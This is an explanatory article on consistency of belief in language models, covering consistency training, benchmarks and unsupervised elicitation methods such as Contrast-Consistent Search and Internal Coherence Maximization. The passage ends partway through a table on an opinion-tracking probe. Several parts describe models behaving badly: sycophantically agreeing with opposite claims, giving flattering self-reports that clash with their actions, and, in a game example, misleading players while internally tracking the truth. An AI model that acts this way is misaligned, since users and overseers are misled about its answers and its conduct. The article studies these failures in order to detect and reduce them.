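# Whether alignment research should push AI systems toward more consistent beliefs

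## What it means for a model's beliefs to be consistent

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often contradict themselves. A model may change its answer when the user rewords a question, or give two probabilities that cannot both be right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have begun to search a model for claims on which it is consistent, and to train models to contradict themselves less often. Consistent beliefs could make a model more honest and easier for people to check, but could also make it more capable and better at pursuing goals of its own before anyone knows whether those goals are good. Whether alignment research should push for consistency depends first on which of several meanings "consistent beliefs" has.

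### Models, beliefs and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In *pre-training*, its developers show the network the opening of a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and slightly adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a *base model*, which only continues text. To turn this into an assistant, the developers *fine-tune* it, typically by having people or another model rate its answers and making answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

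To make a prediction, the network passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which represents the token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing a large language model (LLM) to using a brain scan to work out whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

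It is not obvious that a language model believes anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a belief needs more than stored information, since dictionaries and animal tracks in snow carry information about the world, but neither dictionaries nor snow have beliefs. A belief must also have truth as its standard, so that a false belief is defective because it is false, unlike a false daydream. A base model may have no beliefs by that test, because its internal states are judged only by how well they help predict text. The paper holds that fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change this. Herrmann and Levinstein put less weight on the training goal, arguing that a system can track the truth as a means to predicting text, much as humans track it although evolution selected them for reproduction.

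A more practical test is whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that it does, at least for highly capable models in a limited set of decision problems. For questions about consistency, it is enough to define a model's belief as a claim that the model treats as true across its answers or its internal representations, whether or not the model is conscious.

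### Five kinds of consistency

At minimum, a consistent model gives the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. "Is Paris in France?" and "Does France contain Paris?" mean the same thing, so if a model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, its answer depends on the phrasing.

Logical consistency also covers claims that differ in content. A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true at once. A model is inconsistent if it accepts that whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air, but denies that whales breathe air. Negation alone can make a model inconsistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model that agrees that cats are mammals, then answers "no" when the question states the same claim as a double negative.

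Probabilistic consistency, which researchers usually call coherence, extends the idea to degrees of belief. For instance, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, imagine a system that assigns a 0.7 chance that the evidence supports a certain claim and a 0.6 chance that it does not. Anyone who buys a bet on each side at those prices is certain to lose money, because two tickets that pay $1 each cost $1.30 together and exactly one pays out.

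A model's description of its own behavior can also be inconsistent with what it does. For example, it may answer a question about file handling by stating that it always asks before deleting anything, then delete a folder without asking in the next task.

Stability over a conversation is the hardest kind of consistency to define, because a belief sometimes ought to change. A model that treats a drug as unsafe at the second turn should still do so at the twentieth, unless the user has given it good reason to change its mind. The textbook rule, Bayesian updating, sets the new probability of a claim equal to its old probability given the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model must follow any such rule in order to have beliefs. In practice, keeping beliefs stable conflicts with revising them when there is good reason. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, 2026) tested seven models, including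 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over conversations spanning several sessions. Models that adapted strongly to the user drifted easily, while models that kept close to the facts missed changes they should have made.

### Scoring several answers together

Standard training has no direct way to express these demands, because it scores one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, make the contrast exact. Write x for an input, y for an output, and pθ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces y in reply to x. In supervised training, developers collect pairs of inputs and good answers and maximise

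Σ log pθ(y | x),

the summed log-probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning they let the model produce its own answers and maximise the average of a reward, REWARD(x, y). Either way, each term contains one input and one output. Pres and colleagues propose to add a *consistency function* φ (phi), which takes a whole group of inputs and outputs and returns a higher number the better the outputs fit together. Training then also tries to raise

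E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ], with each yᵢ drawn from pθ(· | xᵢ),

where E stands for the average over the answers that the model might give.

A simple φ has an if-then form. Choose a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs, and let φ be −1 when R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise. For rewording, R is "these questions mean the same" and S is "these answers mean the same". For a question and its negation, S becomes "these answers are opposites". In an illustration by Pres and colleagues, one user asks for confirmation that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, another asks for confirmation that it is harmful, and the model answers "yes" to both. A rater who reads only one of the conversations may well give it full marks. A function that takes both conversations as its input returns −1. (This habit of agreeing with the user, sycophancy, is a main target of consistency training.)

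An if-then φ of this sort does not refer to the correct answer, so researchers can apply it where they have no answer key. But a model that never commits to anything also gets a perfect score. Pres and colleagues, who do not ask for perfect consistency, therefore want developers to combine φ with ordinary training, for instance by maximising the usual objective plus λ times the consistency score, where λ sets how much consistency counts.

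Numbers make the idea concrete. Let A be "the train leaves late" and B "the passenger misses her connection". In three separate conversations a model gives P(A) = 0.7, P(B given A) = 0.8 and P(A and B) = 0.4. But the rules of probability require

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The model is inconsistent, and a φ equal to minus the size of the gap would score the three answers at −0.16. None of the numbers looks wrong by itself, and the arithmetic doesn't show which one to change. Raising P(A and B) to 0.56 removes the contradiction, but so does lowering P(B given A) to about 0.57 or lowering P(A) to 0.5. Training on φ alone rewards these repairs equally, even though at most one of them can match how often trains run late and passengers miss connections.

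### Consistent and false

Suppose that a model holds these four beliefs:

- Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- Canberra is not the capital of Australia.
- Australia's federal parliament meets in the capital.
- Australia's federal parliament meets in Sydney.

A model's four beliefs can be consistent with one another even if three of them are false. The model could affirm each belief under any wording, deny its negation, give all four a probability of 1 and repeat them for a hundred turns, and no test of consistency would reveal that any were false.

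If a model's beliefs contradict one another, at least one of them must be false, but beliefs that don't contradict one another can still be false. Calibration is a separate property that people easily confuse with coherence. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true. Researchers can check coherence using only the model's answers, but they need outside facts to check calibration.

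Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured coherence and accuracy on the same questions. He compared the probability a model gave for a claim with the probability implied by its answers to related questions, and with the correct value. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol differed from its own implied answer by 0.08 on average and from the correct one by 0.34, on a log-odds scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of the second error was probably unavoidable, because some questions described the evidence only in words such as "usually". Still, a model can be nearly coherent but noticeably wrong. Within each of the seven models, the answers that were less consistent with the model's other answers also tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

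### What makes an internal state a belief

All this concerns what a model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting an internal representation, such as one a probe might find, as a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on settled questions whose answers the model should know. If beliefs are to explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. Accuracy is not sufficient, though, because a probe can learn something that merely coincides with truth in its training data. The two philosophers found this when they retested an existing probe. It classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

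*Coherence* means that the model's beliefs stay consistent when sentences are reworded and follow logic and the rules of probability. It also requires that the method for reading beliefs work on combinations of sentences. If it works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and". *Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. *Use* means that the model uses the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by pushing the activations for a true sentence toward falsehood and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

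Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a model's beliefs must be coherent to some degree. If a probe classifies "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false, there is no good answer to what the model believes. But they think coherence is too weak to identify beliefs without their other conditions, because too many properties satisfy it. The property "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like truth when sentences are negated or reworded, and so does "this is true in a certain imaginary world". As in the Sydney problem, a perfectly coherent representation inside the network may therefore represent something other than truth. Their coherence condition does not cover stability over time, or agreement between a model's reports about itself and its behavior.

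Consistency of belief also differs from *preference coherence*, which concerns choices. A system has coherent preferences if its choices fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. A system that picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has no such ranking, even if its beliefs about the drinks are good. Decision theorists often infer beliefs and desires together from the bets a person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a language model's beliefs inside its network, partly because they doubt that the betting method works for language models, which cannot collect their winnings and might not care about money if they could. Knowing a model's beliefs would still not reveal its aims, since true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive its users as well as one that aims to inform them. Whether consistent beliefs tend to come with coherent goals is a separate dispute.

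### How inconsistent models are

Consistency varies a great deal with the model and the kind of consistency tested. Gu and Chen wrote 350 families of logic questions, each with one base question and four reformulations. A model passed a family only if it answered all five questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. It rarely failed on plain rewordings. Most of its failures were on double negatives and on contrapositives, which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed between 86% and 90% of families, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model specialised in step-by-step reasoning, passed 96.9%. More reasoning did not always help. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 improved on nested negations but lost the gain by answering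 "cannot be determined" to answerable questions about "all" and "some".

How consistent a model's probabilities appear also depends on how they are measured. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, with its step-by-step thinking switched off. The model rejected both statements in 196 pairs. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.29 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 0.12 when they had the model write them out as numbers.

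The strongest recent models do much better on a harder test. In October 2026 Potash gave models short records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked in separate calls for four probabilities: that a claim was true, that the source was careful, that the claim was true if the source was careful, and that it was true if the source was careless. The last three answers imply a value for the first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed that value by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but its errors mostly scattered around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency. The test had 90 questions, too few to rank most of the models in the middle.

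Models look far less consistent on contested issues. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) took about 115,000 controversies from Wikipedia and wrote two prompts for each, asking the model to explain why it believes one side and then why it believes the other. A second model judged whether the two replies took the same stance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores ran from 7 for the base model GLM-4.5-Air to 69 for Claude Haiku 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68 and 66, GPT-5 scored 26 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.

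These scores need careful interpretation. A model gets full marks for refusing both prompts in a pair. Haiku 3.5 did so in 15% of cases, but Sonnet 4 scored almost the same while doing so in only 2%. The judge gave an average of only 82 to pairs that the researchers had written to agree, so the top scores are closer to the highest achievable score than they look. A model that reads "explain why you believe" as a request for a persuasive essay will also argue for both sides, so its answers are weak evidence of what it treats as true. VAL-Bench measures how steady a model's stance is on questions of value, and most of the models it tested are now old. *VALCON* (2026), a newer benchmark, checks whether a model keeps to the same values across paired roles.

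Giving the same answer repeatedly is poor evidence that a model holds a belief firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. To tell firm beliefs from brittle ones in advance, they also asked about neighbouring facts. If the main question was about who held an office, for example, they might ask about the rest of that person's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions.

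They also tested the score on four models (Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B and two versions of Qwen3-30B) with milder interference. Under pressure from peers, the Qwen3 model from the first experiment lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the facts whose neighbouring facts it knew best, and 28.8% on those whose neighbouring facts it knew worst. The other three models showed the same pattern. Because the score counts correct answers, it reflects both knowledge of a subject and consistency about it, and the experiment cannot show which of them protects a belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes how strongly a model holds a single claim from how stable that claim is within a system of beliefs.

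Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for changes that the conversation does not reveal. They had models play a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks one of ten numbers or objects and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, and then continued the original. GPT-4o changed its number in 43% of turns and its object in 23%, without ever contradicting itself in its answers to the other player. DeepSeek-v3.1 changed in 38% of turns in both games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number at every turn and its object in 12% of turns. Seed-1.6 changed least often, in 17% of turns for numbers and 11% for objects. The results may also mean that the models never settled on an item and made one up whenever someone asked.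 The drift stopped being a problem when the researchers left the chosen item in the text of the conversation. An arbitrary secret is also weaker than a belief about the world, which a model's training supports.

Models' accounts of themselves are no more reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared what 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, reported about their working habits with what they did in everyday tasks. In 51% of cases, the habit a model named most often was the one it showed most often, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves were too flattering and no more accurate than reports by smaller models.

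## How consistency is used to find what a model takes to be true

Fine-tuning on labels from people, such as ratings of a model's answers, works only as well as those people can judge. They may be unable to check an answer, such as a long proof in an unfamiliar field, or they may give high marks to a mistake that pleases them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that making models more capable probably won't solve this problem, because it lies in what training rewards. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect.

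Such a model may still represent the truth internally, since truth is useful for many tasks. Burns and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to play Diplomacy, a game in which players have reasons to lie. The system's messages might mislead other players while its activations still distinguish lies from honest statements. To find that distinction without labels, researchers need a property that truth has and most other features of a text lack. Logical consistency is a natural candidate because researchers can check it without knowing which statements are true.

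*Unsupervised elicitation* means drawing out what a model knows without using human labels. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for consistency in the model's activations. Another, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for it in a set of labels that the model helps choose.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from a list of yes-or-no questions and a model whose weights stay fixed. Burns and colleagues turn each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token. One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which.

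The two texts also differ in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only this word could classify every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false, and this would be perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers *normalise* the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". This removes the constant difference between the two groups and leaves the differences that vary from question to question, including which answer is correct.

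The probe takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is the *confidence loss*, which is small when at least one probability is close to 0.

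Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.25. The method needs both losses. A probe trained only on the consistency loss could reach a perfect score by giving 0.5 to every text, and one trained only on the confidence loss could do so by giving 0 to every text, which would mark both a statement and its negation as false.

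To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example that gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". But the loss would also be 0.05 if the two outputs were swapped, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, provided the model can handle the word "and". If a statement from one group is joined to a statement from the other, the combined statement is false because one of its parts is false. The group CCS puts it in is therefore the false group.

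### What CCS achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, including GPT-J and T5, and on ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of direct questioning did.

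The more important test was whether CCS would stay accurate when a model's outputs became unreliable. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This fits the idea that a model can "know" an answer it does not give, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the strangeness of the prompt may have caused the drop, rather than any tendency to imitate falsehoods. The paper also did not test a model that was actively lying.

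Later work changed the explanation of why CCS succeeds. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS does well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. When they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, probes that used only consistency did little better, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

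They explain this by how much the activations vary along the direction a probe reads. If the activations barely vary along that direction, the probe's outputs for both texts in a contrast pair are near 0.5 and sum to about 1 whatever the texts say, so the probe is consistent without distinguishing between them. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions along which activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions in contrast pairs, because the two texts differ in little besides truth. CCS therefore relies heavily on truth being a prominent feature of the activations, and consistency alone identifies truth poorly.

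Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. This turns the search into a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights. Ordinary CCS can depend on them heavily. On one dataset of sentence pairs, its accuracy averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

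A probe of this kind also works only if one direction keeps its meaning wherever the model is used. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction may not keep its meaning. They used true labels to find a direction for factuality in Google's Gemma 3, then replayed conversations in which a model makes unusual claims, such as that it is conscious. The direction still separated true from false answers to basic science questions. But it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", and answers the researchers counted as false scored as more factual. CCS also reads a fixed direction and has no protection against such a reversal.

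### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) looks for consistency among labels instead of activations. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a collection of unlabelled claims and searches for a set of True and False labels that fit together. Researchers can then use these labels as they would use labels from people, either as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model.

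A score with two parts defines how well the labels fit. The first part, *mutual predictability*, measures how easily a base model can guess each label from all the others. The researchers show the model every other claim with its label, add the claim in question, and read off the probability that the model gives to that claim's label. Write xᵢ for a claim, yᵢ for its label and D for the whole labelled set. Mutual predictability is then

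P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and labels).

If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as correct arithmetic, each one is easy to guess from the rest. Random labels are hard to guess. Unfortunately, so many True labels in a row that the model expects another are also easy to guess, and a set in which every label is True can score very well. The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts contradictions under simple rules. Two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be better than response B if B is better than A. The full score is

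U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues usually start with α = 50.

A set of 2,560 claims, the size they used for two of their benchmarks, has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, far too many to check. ICM instead builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw a claim, either new or already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the others.
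3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of labels for those two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step comes from *simulated annealing*, a search technique that accepts some bad moves early on so that it does not get stuck with the first passable solution. If a change would lower the score, the search accepts it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 3 points has a 74% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about a 10% chance after a thousand steps.

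### One maths problem, step by step

In one problem from the researchers' data, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and gives eight to each of five friends. How many were in each box? Solution A adds the 40 pencils he gave away to the 10 he kept and divides by ten boxes, which gives 5. Solution B leaves out the 10 he kept and gets 4.

Suppose the random start has labelled A False and B True. The table shows the four possible labellings of A and B with invented probabilities, with the labels on all other problems held fixed. The score uses α = 50 and includes only the contributions of A and B. A contradiction lowers the score by 2 points because the formula counts each pair in both orders.

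| Label of A | Label of B | Probability of A's label | Probability of B's label | Sum of logs | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | 0.3 | 0.4 | −2.12 | 0 | −106.0 |
| True | True | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.97 | 2 | −100.3 |
| True | False | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.33 | 0 | −16.4 |
| False | False | 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.81 | 0 | −140.7 |

The search now draws A again. Given the other labels, the model gives True a probability of 0.7, so A's label changes to True. A and B now contradict each other, because they give different answers and both count as correct. The score still rises from −106.0 to −100.3, because the penalty for the contradiction is tiny compared with the gain in predictability. A search using only the score would therefore keep the contradiction. Wen and colleagues saw many contradictions survive this way, so they added the repair in step 3. The repair compares the three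 consistent rows and chooses the third, with A True and B False. This row scores 89.6 points higher than the starting labels, so the search keeps it.

If a third solution gives the total, 50, as its answer, labelling it True will contradict A, and the search will make the same kind of comparison again. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, 5. But the result is right only because the invented probabilities favour correct arithmetic. The first row, which treats the wrong solution as the right one, satisfies the constraint equally well.

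ICM therefore needs a concept that the base model already represents strongly. To show what happens without one, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the "better" of two poems. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun.

### How ICM compared with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. In the first, the model judges whether solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset are correct. In the second, it judges whether proposed answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, are true. In the third, based on the Alpaca dataset, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others,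 and measured accuracy on new examples.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Crowd workers | – | – | 65.5% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe, no fine-tuning | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

On maths and misconceptions, ICM came within about a point of the true labels. Alpaca has no answer key, so the researchers tested the models against the majority view of four people. Training on ICM's labels beat training on a single crowd worker's label for each example. ICM also did much better than CCS, even though the CCS figures use whichever layer and direction turned out most accurate.

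The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They also tested ICM on deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which models outperform people. They chose this task only to test the method. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as training on the true labels. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks like this, where human labels would hold the model back. Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant with ICM instead of human labels.

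Removing the logical constraints lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every comparison the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's success and that the constraints mainly prevent degenerate results like this one.

### Which parts of ICM matter

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues questioned that conclusion by building methods from parts of ICM that needed less compute. None of these methods optimised mutual predictability directly. The researchers measured what fraction of the gap each method closed between the base model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with true labels. If those accuracies were 50% and 70%, for instance, a method that reached 65% would close three-quarters of the gap.

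The simplest method puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap on the three datasets, apparently because the examples show the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, one example with a random label did almost as well as several with true labels. On the maths task, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with true ones.

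In *bootstrapping*, the model labels some claims without any examples, then uses those labels as examples in a prompt to label a second batch, and the new labels as examples for a third. Shrivastava and colleagues also enforced consistency after each round. For each maths problem, they marked the solution the model was most confident in as True, along with any others that reached the same number, and marked the rest False. If the model doubted all the solutions, they marked them all False. Bootstrapping with this correction closed 83% to 100% of the gap when they used the labels as examples in a prompt, and 91% to 99% when they fine-tuned the model on them.

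Bootstrapping also requires far less computation than ICM. Each time ICM evaluates a label, it must recompute the probabilities of all the labels it has already assigned, so the computation grows with the square of the number of claims. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and four H200 chips, ICM took hours to label 256 claims, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. In real use, nobody could stop the search at the peak, because finding the peak requires true labels. The comparison with bootstrapping therefore relies on the ICM scores that Wen and colleagues reported. A stray space at the end of their prompt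 may have lowered those scores.

They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule relied on the true labels, requiring two answers to a question to get the same label if the dataset marked both true or both false. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset gives the same label to London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If a model is sure of the correct label for Rome, the rule gives it the correct labels for the other three. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than its results on the other two tasks.

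With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, training on true labels raised accuracy by around 10 more points. Most of the unsupervised methods tested did not improve, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge cannot do. They did not test ICM at that size. They also see no strong reason to expect these techniques to extract superhuman knowledge, since a widespread human error can be as consistent as the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, later found no technique that was reliable under more realistic conditions.

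Coherent labels can still be useful. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how people in different countries and political groups answer survey questions. For comparison, they scrambled ICM's labels to make a second set that was equally accurate but less coherent. In both survey datasets, the model scored about eight points higher on new questions when its prompt used examples from the coherent set instead of the scrambled one. Wen and colleagues had found the same effect on their benchmarks. A model seems to learn more from labels that all fit one pattern, including the mistaken ones, than from labels with the same number of random mistakes.

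Both findings can be true, because bootstrapping also produces coherent labels. Each round conditions new labels on old ones, which tends to make them predictable from one another even though nobody optimises for that. A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), treats simple bootstrapping and ICM as related ways of optimising coherence. The follow-up casts doubt on the need for ICM's slow search, at least on benchmarks this easy.

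### Moral judgements

Methods that don't need labels suit moral questions, since people disagree about the answers and labels reflect the biases of whoever writes them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to four open-weight base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. One of their datasets, the Commonsense Norm Bank, collects everyday judgements such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 of these, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models did.

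ICM's results were uneven on a second dataset, ETHICS, which covers several kinds of moral reasoning. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Models fine-tuned on human labels were still more accurate than ICM's own labels on this dataset, although fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

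The third test looked for social bias. It combined human rights with 213 identities to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error when the model failed to affirm the right. Error rates were 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. However, a method that labelled every statement True would make no errors, and mutual predictability favours uniform labels when no constraint rules them out. Part of the improvement may therefore come from that tendency rather than from less biased judgement.

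On ETHICS, unlike in arithmetic, accuracy means agreement with human annotators. They were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so a high score shows that ICM recovered moral views common among such people, who also wrote much of the text from which models learn. Mahbub and colleagues found that the method worked less evenly when they used it to predict views in particular countries. Compared with prompting a chat model without examples, ICM's labels improved accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. For groups that the model represented poorly, they used human answers only for the questions whose ICM labels were hardest to predict from the other labels. These answers improved the model's predictions more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

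## When coherence picks out the truth and when it picks out something else

CCS and ICM both assume that truth is consistent, that a capable model represents it, and that few other properties of a text are as consistent. If so, the most consistent reading of the activations (CCS) or the most coherent set of labels (ICM) is probably the true one.

Truths are logically consistent with one another, although this doesn't help with questions that have no true answer. There is decent evidence that models represent truth on topics people can check, since probes trained on correct labels usually find this representation. The weakest assumption is that few other properties are as consistent as truth.

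### A probe that follows someone's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked this assumption with a short proof. Take any property that sorts questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other. The property could be as irrelevant as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now imagine a probe that outputs p⁺ = h on the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h on the "No" text. Its CCS loss is

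[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

because the first bracket cancels and either h or 1 − h is always 0. No probe can do better, yet this one's answer to every question is simply h.

Real probes cannot output exactly 0 or 1, but they can come close. Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and each prompt also mentions what a character called Alice thinks. One probe outputs 0.95 for a true statement and 0.05 for a false one. Another outputs 0.95 for a statement Alice agrees with and 0.05 for one she disagrees with. The table lists each probe's output on "It is positive", followed by its output on "It is negative".

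| Review | Alice's opinion | Truth probe | Alice probe | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
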